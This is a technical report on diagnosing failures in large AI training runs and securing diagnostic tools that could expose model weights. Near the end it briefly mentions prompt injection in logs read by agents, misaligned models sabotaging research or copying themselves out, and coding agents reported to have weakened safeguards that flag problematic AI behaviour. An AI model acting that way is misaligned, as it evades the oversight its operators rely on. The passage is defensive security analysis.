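The same bug, which had been in PyTorch for seven years, came back in a later job. Engineers located it in about 15 minutes with OpGuard, a tool that compares two runs operation by operation. OpGuard didn't yet cover this kind of kernel, so it flagged the next operation that read the damaged table. The engineers then found the kernel itself with a one-line change and one more test.

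### How OpGuard compares two runs

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run and looks for the first operation where their results differ by even a single bit. Both runs must implement the same mathematics and start from the same weights and data, but their code can differ. In nine of the 20 ByteDance failures that engineers investigated with OpGuard, the reference was another run of the same code. In the other 11, the reference changed one setting, ran an older version of the code, or used different training software.

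Two correct runs normally produce slightly different numbers, partly because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding a second 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. So if GPUs sum their gradients in a different order in each run, the totals may differ.

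OpGuard removes such differences by fixing the random numbers, the order of the training data, the choice of kernels and the order in which collectives add numbers. It deliberately doesn't fix thread timing. A correct kernel should give the same result whichever thread finishes first, so any difference that remains is probably a bug or a hardware fault.

The comparison has four stages:

1. OpGuard runs both versions of the job for a few steps to find operations that they share, such as an attention block or a normalisation. Zhou and colleagues call these points model-level boundaries. Two versions may divide the work into different kernels, but they should have the same numbers at each boundary.
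2. During the full replay, OpGuard calculates a fingerprint of the tensors (arrays of numbers) that go into and come out of each boundary.
3. It pairs up the fingerprints from the two runs, allowing for operations that one run has merged or carried out in a slightly different order.
4. It goes through the pairs from the beginning until it finds a mismatch, confirms it by comparing the tensors byte by byte, and shows the engineer the operation, the rank and the line of source code.

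Zhou and colleagues define this formally. Let the boundaries of the two runs be

E₁ = (a₁, …, aₘ) and E₂ = (b₁, …, bₙ).

OpGuard pairs each boundary in one run with a boundary in the other that has the same operation, keeping both sequences in order and leaving some boundaries unpaired if necessary. The bitwise alignment is the longest unbroken series of pairs, starting from the first, whose tensors are identical bit for bit. The two runs match throughout this series, so the search for the error starts at the next pair.

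The fingerprint is 32 bits long, whatever the size of the tensor. OpGuard splits the tensor into 32-bit pieces and combines them with XOR, which records whether the number of 1s in each position is odd or even. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, and a random error has about a one in four billion chance of leaving it unchanged. But swapping two rows does not change it, and two identical errors cancel out. Zhou and colleagues accept these gaps because a more thorough fingerprint would take longer to calculate.

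OpGuard has three modes, which Zhou and colleagues tested on 8 to 512 processors:

| Mode | What it checks | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| Online detection | A few communication steps | 0–1% |
| Trusted | All operations except a short list that engineers consider reliable | 25–44% |
| Full | All operations | 78–94% |

Only the online mode has low enough overhead to leave on, and it checks for faulty machines. Engineers use the other two modes for replays. Both still add far less overhead than saving every tensor in full, which would make training about 3,000 times slower.

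### What OpGuard found

Engineers used OpGuard on the 20 failures after simpler methods hadn't worked, and it led them to the faulty operation every time. Zhou and colleagues had reliable records of how long manual diagnosis had taken for 11 of the failures. The median was four days, compared with five minutes for OpGuard.

These times aren't quite comparable. The manual figure covers everything from opening a ticket to proposing a fix. The OpGuard figure is an engineer's estimate of the time needed to open the results, look at the first mismatch and confirm it, and it apparently leaves out the replay. A replay can be short, since 13 of the 20 failures produced a mismatch at the first step, but one took 4,955 steps. Even so, OpGuard is clearly useful if it finds bugs after days of unsuccessful expert work.

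Of the 20 failures, 18 came from software and two from hardware. In one hardware case, a single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong expert in a mixture-of-experts model. About 30 operations later, the job crashed with an error about mismatched array sizes, which looked like an ordinary bug. Diagnosing it took 14 days by hand and 30 minutes with OpGuard.

OpGuard's online mode has also detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption. Zhou and colleagues describe 21 of the machines involved. All 21 had passed the manufacturers' tests before their jobs started, and stress tests later confirmed that they were faulty.

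OpGuard depends on finding a good reference. If a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, a job will match any other run of the same code. Engineers then need to compare it with a version without the bug, which requires some idea of where the bug might be. In one case, ByteDance's code failed to set certain unused entries in the embedding to zero, and a comparison with different training software revealed the error.

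The failure also has to recur in the replay. One ByteDance job failed on 1,024 machines but ran normally when engineers replayed it on 512, because the faulty machine was in the other half. Software could run the whole comparison on a cluster without shell access, but the replay needs the real weights and data, so it would have to stay inside the protected network.

### Testing the machines

After a NaN loss, ByteRobust has every machine run a small reference model for one step. This test needs no second run for comparison because all machines should produce the same output. In one configuration, each machine splits the model across its eight GPUs with 2-way tensor, 2-way pipeline and 2-way data parallelism, so the test covers communication within the machine as well as arithmetic.

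A single step can easily miss an intermittent fault. If a machine fails the test in one run out of 50, as Lei and colleagues' GPU did with their small model, it would take 149 runs to reach a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

As a last resort, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the job twice, grouping the machines differently each time. In Wan and colleagues' example, the 24 machines first form six rows of four consecutive machines, then six columns of four machines spaced six apart. Machines, rows and columns are numbered from 0.

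If machine 13 is faulty, the first replay fails in row 3 (13 divided by 4, rounded down) and the second fails in column 1 (the remainder of 13 divided by 6). Machine 13 is the only machine in both that row and that column.

This works only if a row has no more machines than there are columns. Four consecutive numbers leave four different remainders when divided by six, so a row and a column can share at most one machine. With rows of six and only four columns, machines 13 and 17 would be in the same row and the same column, and the replays couldn't distinguish them.

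Both replays also have to trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in six of them. If each replay has a 60% chance of triggering the fault, both will trigger it only 36% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues built a newer ByteDance system, SDCHunter, which replays the job with its original weights and data. They consider this necessary because many GPUs fail only with the kernels and values that caused the original problem.

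After a suspicious event such as a loss spike, SDCHunter divides the copies of the model into two halves and gives both halves the same data. It compares fingerprints wherever one pipeline stage passes data to the next. If a copy in one half doesn't match its counterpart in the other, a third replay on spare machines shows which of them is wrong. The job can then continue without the suspect machines, usually within an hour. SDCHunter then compares the suspect machines with healthy ones layer by layer and identifies a GPU within another hour.

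By mid-2026, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. It slows a job by less than 4% while it collects fingerprints. It also requires training to be reproducible to the last bit at all times, which Zheng and colleagues found changed step times by less than 0.01%. But ByteDance had to rewrite some kernels to make training reproducible, and a company without engineers who can do this might find it much harder.

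### How much the manufacturers' tests miss

Operators usually start with diagnostics from the GPU's manufacturer. Four groups at ByteDance have published figures for their recall, the share of faulty machines or GPUs that the tests detect:

| Source | Test | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's EUD | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | Manufacturer's diagnostics | 2 of 8 |
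| Zhou and colleagues | Manufacturers' checks before a job | 0 of 21 |

The figures differ mainly because the groups studied different machines. OpGuard's 21 machines had to pass the checks before they could join a job, so the score of zero was inevitable. The eight machines that Lei and colleagues studied had also passed strict tests before they joined the cluster. NVIDIA's diagnostic may therefore still catch most faulty GPUs the first time an operator runs it, but a machine that has already passed needs a different kind of test.

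Longer tests can find more faults, but they can take hours. One GPU at ByteDance made mistakes only with a certain type of number, and not every time. Engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines. ByteRobust now resolves NaN incidents in 71 minutes on average and two hours at most. The average was under two minutes for every other type of incident that Wan and colleagues timed.

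### Checking the arithmetic during the run

A replay starts only after a person or tool has noticed a problem. To catch errors that nobody notices, Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, which checks calculations while the job runs.

One of its methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of B first and multiplies A by the resulting column. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 and the two sides no longer match. For large matrices, computing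 the right side takes very little extra work.

Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so a checksum needs a tolerance and can miss errors smaller than that. AEGIS reduces the problem by adding up the results at 32-bit precision, before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16. In a test with injected errors about the size of the normal rounding difference, the 32-bit checksums caught 98%, while checksums of the rounded results caught none. If a difference is unusually large, AEGIS saves the relevant rows and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU is idle waiting for another pipeline stage. It reports a fault only if the second result differs from the first.

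AEGIS's other main method uses calculations that many training jobs already repeat. To save memory, these jobs discard some intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The two results should be identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. In one case they differed because a single bit had flipped in a stored number, and the memory's error correction had not detected it.

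ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours of training. It detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and added 0.86% to training time. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that rate equals about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two. Three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without AEGIS. SDCHunter would not have started a replay for them because it starts one only after a visible symptom.

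### Errors that still get through

Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed. Its errors occurred outside the model's main layers, in a part that AEGIS doesn't check. AEGIS also skips many small operations that handle each number separately. Lei and colleagues looked for other missed faults by replaying test jobs and investigating crashes. They found none, but they could also have missed a fault that rarely occurs.

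AEGIS can also miss errors in operations it covers, because it applies the checksums to only a sample of calculations. In tests with up to 1,024 GPUs, checking all of them slowed training by at most 2.6%. An operator could accept that slowdown for an especially important run.

A GPU that makes the same mistake every time is harder to catch than one that errs at random. Repeating a calculation on the same GPU would give the same wrong result, so the fingerprints would match. In a matrix multiplication, the checksums would disagree, but AEGIS would then repeat the calculation, get the same wrong result and report no fault. At most, it would issue a warning if the checksum difference were far larger on one copy of the model than on the others. Lei and colleagues saw only irregular errors, but some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed in every replay. SDCHunter would reveal the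 fault by comparing the suspect GPU with a healthy one, but it does this only after an alert. OpGuard's online mode might catch some of these errors when they reach a communication step, though Zhou and colleagues don't report how many it misses.

No published tool reliably catches a bug that gives the same wrong answer on every machine. The numbers agree wherever a tool compares them, and a checksum only confirms that the GPU correctly carried out the wrong calculation. Comparing two runs also misses faulty training data that reached both. Zhou and colleagues mention TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules that normal training obeys and watches for violations. It could catch a bug that breaks one of these rules, but not a bug that looks like normal training.

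The summation bug that OpenAI hit while training GPT-4.5 may have been of this kind, if PyTorch's function always gave the same wrong sum for the same numbers. Rerunning the job with the same code would then have shown no difference. Comparing the function's sums with those from OpenAI's own summation code could have exposed the bug, but only on data that triggered it.

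## How many failures are handled without a person

Automation handled all but three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run without significant manual work, according to Meta's 2024 paper on the model. A few years earlier, Meta's engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand 35 times in two months, on about a sixteenth as many GPUs. Other operators have published encouraging figures, but these measure different outcomes, and none shows how often an engineer logged in to a node.

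### Three meanings of "handled"

A failure can count as handled when the job is running again, when somebody knows which part failed, or when somebody knows why. These moments can be days apart. After the evaluation hang at ByteDance, ByteRobust restarted training automatically, but engineers needed several more days to find the cause.

A program outside the job can restart it without anyone logging in, by stopping the processes, choosing the nodes and loading the last checkpoint. The program has to identify the failed part only if the job would fail again on the same machines. Engineers need to know the cause when they have a bug to fix or when replacement machines keep failing the same way.

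Most published figures count restarts, but *Mycroft* reports how often its tracing system located the fault. In 60% of cases at ByteDance, the system took at most 20 seconds to identify the GPU where the problem began.

### ByteDance's two production jobs

Wan and colleagues report in detail how incidents ended in two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a conventional language model with more than 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion for one month.

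| How the incident ended | Conventional model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic eviction and restart | 128 | 71 |
| Eviction after stack-trace analysis | 15 | 9 |
| Return to older code | 12 | 14 |
| Planned change to code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

The planned changes weren't failures, because engineers had asked for them. Excluding them leaves 249 failures. ByteRobust resolved 223 (90%) by replacing machines and 26 (10%) by reverting to older code.

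These percentages don't show how often automation succeeds, because Wan and colleagues include only incidents that ByteRobust resolved. A failure that an engineer fixed by hand would not appear in the table.

Wan and colleagues also report how failures were handled in 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Evicting a machine after a check during training resolved 32.52% of failures, retrying resolved 22.70%, and returning to older code resolved 9.20%. Another 1.23% needed a replay on small groups of machines. These total 65.65%, and they don't account for the remaining third. The smallest number of failures that fits all four percentages is 163, which would split into 53, 37, 15 and 2, with 56 unexplained.

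Some of the unexplained failures probably ended with an eviction after stack-trace analysis or tests on the stopped job, since ByteRobust uses both methods and neither is on the list. Others may have needed a person, so software could have handled anywhere from two thirds to nearly all of the failures in these jobs.

ByteRobust "identifies" 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures across ByteDance's platform in three months. "Identifies" probably means that the system noticed these failures, not that it found their causes, because the number of implicit failures exactly equals the total of hangs (5,506) and slowdowns (442) in the platform's incident count.

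When ByteRobust worked, it took an average of 93 seconds to recover from CUDA errors, from locating the fault to restarting the job. The usual alternative, running stress tests chosen according to the error message, took 518 seconds. These tests didn't find the cause when it was a human mistake, because the machines were healthy.

### What the share of productive time measures

Operators often summarise recovery with the effective training time ratio, productive training time divided by elapsed time. ByteRobust reached a ratio of up to 97% in the three-month job. The remaining 3% is about 65 hours, or an average of 22 minutes for each of the job's 175 incidents.

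The ratio is very good for a job of this size, but it would have been the same if engineers had restarted the job by hand just as quickly. It also depends on how much work the job loses in each failure. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every training step while slowing the job by less than 0.9%, so a restarted job repeats very little work.

Meta uses a similar measure for its whole fleet. According to PyTorch, Meta's offline training jobs spent more than 90% of their elapsed time training on new data by the end of 2025. Some of the improvement came from changes unrelated to failures. Meta cut the average time for compiling model code by about 40% by storing and sharing earlier results. It also saved about 30 minutes at the end of each job by preparing the finished model on CPU machines instead of GPUs.

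Meta also adjusted how often jobs save checkpoints. Its engineers estimate the training time lost per day as

W = f · I/2 + (T/I) · b

where f is the number of failures per day, I is the interval between checkpoints, T is the time spent training, and b is the time for which each checkpoint holds up the GPUs. The first term is the work lost in failures, which is half an interval per failure on average. The second is the time spent saving.

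In their example, a job fails three times a day and each checkpoint takes 15 seconds. If the job saves every hour, it loses about 96 minutes a day, or 6.7%. The best interval is √(2bT/f), where b is the time each checkpoint takes and f is the number of failures in period T. Here that is about 15.5 minutes, which cuts the loss to 46 minutes, or 3.2%. The ratio rises by more than three percentage points even though the job fails just as often and needs just as much human help.

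The ratio can also fall without any fault, as it does on Meta's fleet when other jobs take GPUs from a running job.

### Automatic retries on a 504-GPU cluster

A simpler system than ByteRobust, used on the cluster described by Lablup, had much less success. It restarted a failed task after about ten minutes, up to a set number of times. Over 73 days it made 12 series of retries, and only four got the job training again. Three of those four needed just one retry. One of the four followed a contained memory error, for which restarting the process is the standard response.

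Lablup compares this 33% success rate with the 12.5% of manual starts (13 of 104) that reached training. Lablup acknowledges that a series has an advantage because it contains about six attempts on average. Six independent attempts with a 12.5% chance each would succeed at least once 55% of the time, so these figures are not evidence that an automatic attempt is more likely to work than a manual one.

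The clearer benefit is that software can respond at night and on weekends. The median gap before a manual restart was two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for an automatic one, but some manual restarts took more than seven hours. Median downtime was 1.9 hours for the four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours.

Even some of the automatic recoveries may have needed a person. In two cases, with downtimes of 3.25 and 9.65 hours, nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, so the cluster couldn't provide the 60 nodes the job needed and retries failed for hours. Somebody presumably had to renew the licences before a retry could work.

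The other eight series never recovered, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. One job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. The failed series used 2.7% of total training time. Lablup suggests waiting longer after each failed attempt, and calling an operator instead of retrying after the most serious fault codes.

Predicting failures would reduce the need for recovery, but Lablup made little progress on it. Its engineers examined 751 measurements from before ten GPU failures and found none that gave a consistent warning. In many cases, the measurements changed only when the driver reported the fault.

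### Repairs that still need an engineer

Returning to older code gets a job running again, but somebody still has to fix the newer code. ByteDance's two production jobs returned to older code more often when engineers had introduced more new code. In the mixture-of-experts job, which used many custom optimisations, 15% of failures ended this way, compared with 8% for the conventional model. Late in both runs, the engineers added a feature for training on long texts, which caused several more failures.

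Engineers don't have to log in to install a fix. ByteRobust can replace the code on all nodes without setting up the software environment again, which Wan and colleagues call a hot update. For an urgent fix, the system stops the job immediately. It applies other changes at the next failure, or after 24 hours by default if the job keeps running. It stores every change in a database so engineers can trace which version was running. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, a hot update took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for restarting the whole job from the queue.

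All 51 planned changes in the two production jobs went through this process.

Some problems outside the training code also need people. On Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck slowed jobs on 60 nodes but had not appeared in tests on two to four nodes. Engineers from five organisations, including the cloud provider, NVIDIA and the storage supplier, diagnosed it together using a shared monitoring system. Lablup believes no single team could have isolated the problem. A shell on one node would probably not have helped much, because each team needed the others' data and expertise.

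### AI agents that read the records

Much of the remaining work is reading and interpreting records from thousands of ranks. Several companies now give part of this work to AI agents.

Earlier systems relied mainly on logs. Wan and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Hu and colleagues that combined fixed rules with a language model that read the logs after a job had stopped. Wan's group objects that the system didn't use information about what the processes were doing at the time, which is especially useful for hangs and other failures without a clear error message.

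Meta's agent uses this kind of information to diagnose communication timeouts. Liu and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The agent lines up the last recorded activity of every rank and groups ranks that behaved alike.
2. It goes back through the sequence of collectives to find the earliest point where the groups differ.
3. It reads the source code at that point and looks for a condition that could differ between ranks.
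4. It suggests two or three extra log lines or checks to confirm the explanation.

Suppose most ranks are waiting in all-reduce number 812, a few have only reached 811, and one has stopped issuing collectives. The timeout message reports the all-reduce as the failure. The agent finds that the rank that stopped issuing collectives had left the training step early, perhaps because its code caught an error and carried on, or because a rule for stopping early applied only to its own data. The fix is to make all ranks leave or continue the step together. PyTorch's fr_trace program can already find where the ranks differ, but the agent can also read the code and explain why.

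Looking for the earliest difference should help engineers avoid some wrong leads. In Meta's all_to_all case, it would probably have led them straight to the earlier collective, which had the wrong input sizes.

An engineer still has to check the agent's explanation and write the fix. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent is right, and their worked example is hypothetical.

The same agent could also look for code that might cause a hang before it does, for example by flagging decisions that may differ between ranks. PyTorch Monarch, a newer framework, can prevent some of these hangs, though not hardware faults, by having a central controller coordinate the collectives instead of each rank deciding separately.

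AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes an agent that works from telemetry. It follows written procedures based on senior engineers' methods. Each procedure covers which measurements to request from Prometheus (a widely used monitoring database), how to interpret them and what to check next. Once the measurements are in the database, an agent like this should not need access to the nodes.

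A post for @Scale (2026) describes agents that investigate incidents in large computer systems. Human experts identify problems that recur across teams, teach the agents to recognise them and keep refining the agents' work. This approach may suit training clusters too.

### What OpenAI's 79% measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how AI is speeding up the company's own research, puts the success rate of agents that monitor training runs at 79%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that this is an estimate for 1 August to 18 October and covers watching runs for problems without human intervention.

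The 79% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, not of the failures in training runs. Many of these tasks may have involved runs where nothing went wrong. If three quarters of them did, and the agents got all of those right, they would have needed to succeed in only 16% of the remaining tasks to reach 79% overall.

Monitoring a run is also easier than repairing it. The agents' success rate was 35% for launching training runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure, which is probably more similar to fixing the code behind a failure. TechRadar also notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

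For an earlier report in the same series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out could make the agents look better than they are if the uncertain tasks failed more often than the rest. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI has since updated its methods, so these details may not all apply to the 79%.

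The September report also contains some indirect evidence that agents are replacing human help. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. This is decent evidence that agents can do work that used to need an expert, although many of the questions may have been about settings and code rather than broken GPUs.

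An agent's diagnoses would be easier to judge on old failures whose causes engineers have already confirmed. An operator could give the agent only the records saved at the time and count how often it named the right cause. Some test cases should have too little evidence for a diagnosis, because an agent that always answers confidently could lead operators to replace healthy machines or change working code. The agent would need only copies of the records for this test, not a login. Withholding a login is sensible in any case, since EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's own coding agents weakened safeguards designed to flag problematic AI behaviour.

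## Whether diagnostic tools open other ways to the data

An operator can stop engineers from logging in, but diagnosis still depends on programs that have access to the training job. Some of these programs can read the job's memory, and others accept requests over the network or replace the job's code. Anyone who gains control of one gets part of the access that the engineers gave up. How much they get depends on the tool's permissions, on who can trigger it and on what it produces:

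| Tool | Access on the node | Who or what can trigger it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder | Runs inside the training process | A timeout or error, another rank, or a program that can write to its pipe or reach its web server | Log of collectives with call stacks |
| PyTorch's debug server | Runs a small server on every rank | Anyone who can reach its port | Stack traces, recorder data, performance profiles |
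| Py-spy | Can read another process's memory | Any program with that permission | Stack traces |
| ARGUS | Uses py-spy and loads a library into the training process | Always on | Timings and stack traces |
| GPU core dump | Can copy GPU memory | An error, or a program that can write to its pipe | The GPU's state, with or without its memory |
| ByteRobust's controller | Can restart the job and replace its code | Alarms, and engineers who submit new code | Test results and a restarted job |

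Py-spy reports only function names and line numbers, but the permission it needs allows reading all of the training process's memory. That memory can contain parts of the weights, for example while the job is saving a checkpoint.

ARGUS, Tencent's tracing system, runs py-spy continuously. Zhou and colleagues explain that it also loads a tracing library into the training process through an environment variable, which the process reads when it starts. Nobody has to change the training code, but a change to the job's settings can put new code in the same process as the weights, so a security review has to cover the settings too.

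ByteRobust's controller is probably the most powerful tool in the table, although it doesn't need to read any memory. It can install new code on every node, and that code can read the weights. Being able to submit any code would therefore give someone roughly the same access as a shell on every node. In a Weight Enclave the nodes would refuse unsigned code, so the protection would depend on who can sign code.

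### A debug server without a password

PyTorch's debug server has no access control of its own, and PyTorch's documentation says the server "is not designed to be secure." The function that starts it has settings for ports, time limits and an output directory, but none for a password or any other way to identify the caller. According to PyTorch's source code, the server on each rank listens on all of the node's network interfaces, so other machines can reach it unless the operator blocks them. The server is off until the training program starts it.

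A caller also benefits from the server's permissions. The server can use py-spy to read the training process's memory, so a person without permission to read that memory could still request a stack trace from the server. The person would get only the trace, which is much less than a shell would give them.

The rest of PyTorch's communication software has a more serious weakness, which turning off the debug server would not fix. The *Security Policy* included with PyTorch 2.6 states that, for performance reasons, PyTorch's distributed features have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere, and anyone with access to the network can run code with the job's privileges.

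The network boundary is therefore at least as important as the ban on logins. An operator who removes all shell access but lets employees' computers reach the training network still leaves a way to run code on the nodes.

A program can trigger PyTorch's flight recorder by writing anything to a dedicated pipe. A false trigger only produces an unnecessary log. An operator should restrict the trigger for a full core dump much more tightly, because setting it off falsely would produce a copy of the weights held on the GPU.

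### Records that can run code

The flight recorder saves each rank's records as a pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle can contain instructions as well as data, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a malicious one can run arbitrary code. It recommends loading files only from trusted sources and relying on signatures.

The danger here is mostly to the machine that analyses the records. An attacker who controlled one training node could use a file from that node to attack the analysis machine, which may hold records from many jobs and credentials for other systems. Capping outgoing data would not help, because such a file can be small.

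A loader that accepts only certain kinds of object reduces the risk, but it can have bugs too. PyTorch's restricted loader for model files had a flaw that could have let a malicious file run code despite the restrictions, according to *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, an entry in the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

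The better solution is a format that can hold only data. In PyTorch 2.6, a program can request the recorder's records as JSON, a plain-text data format, according to the source file *FlightRecorder.cpp*. But the JSON version leaves out the call stacks, which Meta's engineers needed in both of their published cases. An operator could instead send out only the text files that PyTorch's debug server writes, or convert the pickles in an isolated process inside the cluster.

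### What the records reveal without the weights

The recorder doesn't store tensor contents, but the sizes, data types and call stacks it records reveal a lot about the model and how the company trains it. The file also lists which ranks belong to each process group.

For example, suppose the records show 8-way tensor parallelism and 8-way pipeline parallelism, and that each rank sums about 15.6 billion gradient values per step. If the model is conventional, it has about 64 × 15.6 billion parameters, or one trillion. The data types show which number formats the company uses, and the function names may reveal an unpublished method.

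*A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) presents RankLens, a tool that can collect two kinds of trace. A timing trace records what ran, when it ran and how the ranks communicated, but not the contents of any tensor. It is enough to replay the job's structure and timing. A full trace also records tensor contents, which RankLens needs only for restoring the values that ranks received from each other.

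The timing trace added less than 4% to training time in tests on 8 to 64 GPUs. The full trace added more, so RankLens collects it only for selected diagnoses. Keeping the two traces separate also helps security. A full trace could contain the model's weights, because some training methods split them across GPUs and use collectives to gather them when needed.

Some operators already treat this kind of data as sensitive. Jia and colleagues published the code for NIXT but no data from real training runs, because "production telemetry is confidential". Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. Call stacks and tensor sizes could be among the information that needs this protection.

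### How the records compare in size with the weights

A rough estimate shows which outputs could leave a cluster with a strict limit on outgoing data. It assumes:

- a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2 TB of weights
- 10,000 ranks, each with one GPU and 80 GB of GPU memory
- about 2 MB of flight recorder data per rank, the size of a full buffer
- a cap of 50 GB per month, as in RAND's SL5 example

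One full set of recorder files is then 10,000 × 2 MB = 20 GB, or 1% of the size of the weights. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues estimate that 10,000 GPUs produce 6 to 60 GB of raw kernel traces per minute.

| Output | Size | Time to send under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| An fr_trace report on one mismatch | About 1 KB | Under a second |
| One set of recorder files | 20 GB | 12 days |
| Full memory of one GPU | 80 GB | 7 weeks |
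| One hour of raw kernel traces | 360 GB to 3.6 TB | 7 months to 6 years |
| The weights | 2 TB | 3.3 years |
| One day of Mycroft's records | 3 TB | 5 years |
| Full memory of all GPUs | 800 TB | 1,300 years |

The cap would block almost all raw traces and full dumps and allow about two sets of recorder files per month. Compression would allow more sets, but at the Llama 3 run's failure rate per GPU, a job on 10,000 GPUs would fail about five times a day.

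Raising the cap to make room for diagnostics would defeat its purpose. If every failure produced a full set of recorder files, the operator would need to send out 100 GB a day, and a thief could use the same allowance to take the weights in 20 days. With a cap high enough for Mycroft's records, the theft would take 16 hours.

Even small core dumps can expose model weights. If each copy of the model is split across 64 GPUs, every GPU holds about 31 GB of weights, and a full dump contains them in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues point out that sensitive data has to be unencrypted while a chip is computing with it. Dumps from all 64 GPUs would contain the entire model.

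Anthropic has already adopted limits of this kind, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper traces the idea to a 2024 proposal. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights, along with two-person approval and change controls. These safeguards are meant to stop non-state thieves, so they are weaker than SL5. The report's summary gives no figure for the bandwidth limit.

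### AI agents with a shell

An operator could keep people off the nodes by giving a shell to an AI agent instead. The data would still be exposed, because the agent could read whatever an engineer with a shell could read. Control over the agent would therefore be as sensitive as a login. Anyone who can write the agent's instructions, use its credentials or change the model it runs on has that control.

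The text that an agent reads can also influence it. For example, an error message might quote training data from the internet that contains instructions meant for an AI system. Thiergart and colleagues warn about malicious inputs to language models that review code, and consider reliable detection an unsolved research problem. An agent that reads logs is vulnerable in much the same way.

The agent's own behaviour is another risk. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems, as a form of insider threat. The defences they describe against state attackers also address much of this threat, but their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models.

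Agents do have some security advantages over people. An operator can log every command, keep the agent on a network with no outgoing connections, and delete its working memory after each investigation. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxes for agents recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and having an operator approve one-off exceptions. It warns that an agent could leak files, credentials or its conversation history through any permitted destination.

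The safest arrangement is an agent that reads copies of the records and has no access to the nodes. Meta's and AMD's diagnostic agents can already work this way. If an agent needs more information, it could choose from a fixed list of signed commands. Letting it write its own commands inside a Weight Enclave would break the ban on unsigned code, just as giving an engineer a shell would.

### Limiting what the tools can do

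Most of these risks have known defences. One is to sign the programs that collect diagnostic data, but a signature doesn't show that a program is harmless, so somebody has to review the code before it is signed. Small tools are easier to review. *Mycroft* reports adding about 1,100 lines of C++ to NCCL, while the parts of ARGUS that monitor the job have about 2,700 lines of C++ and 16,700 of Python, plus a modified py-spy.

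A fixed format for outgoing data would limit both its size and what it reveals. The flight recorder can already leave out individual collectives and return only the process groups and three numbers for each, which identify the last collective the rank queued, the last it started and the last it completed. If each of 10,000 ranks belonged to five groups and each number took eight bytes, the numbers would total 1.2 MB and could be sent out in about a minute at the average rate the cap allows. They would often be enough to show which rank fell behind, without revealing any tensor sizes or source code. Engineers would still need the call stacks to find out why it fell behind, but those could stay inside for analysis.

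A one-way connection only lets data out, so nobody outside could send requests to the debug server or the controller. This suits tools that export data on a schedule or after a timeout, but engineers outside can't ask for more detail.

For requests from inside, an operator could put a service in front of the debug server that checks the caller's identity, logs the request and passes on only approved commands. The operator would also need to block direct connections to the server's ports, since PyTorch can't distinguish authorised callers from others.

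Requiring two people to approve every request would be too slow. If a job on 10,000 GPUs waited an hour for the second approval, it would waste 10,000 GPU-hours. The US government security catalogue behind the SL5 draft also advises organisations to consider the risk of dual approval when public safety requires an immediate response. A sensible policy would collect stack traces and group summaries automatically, and require two approvals for full memory dumps, new commands and new code.
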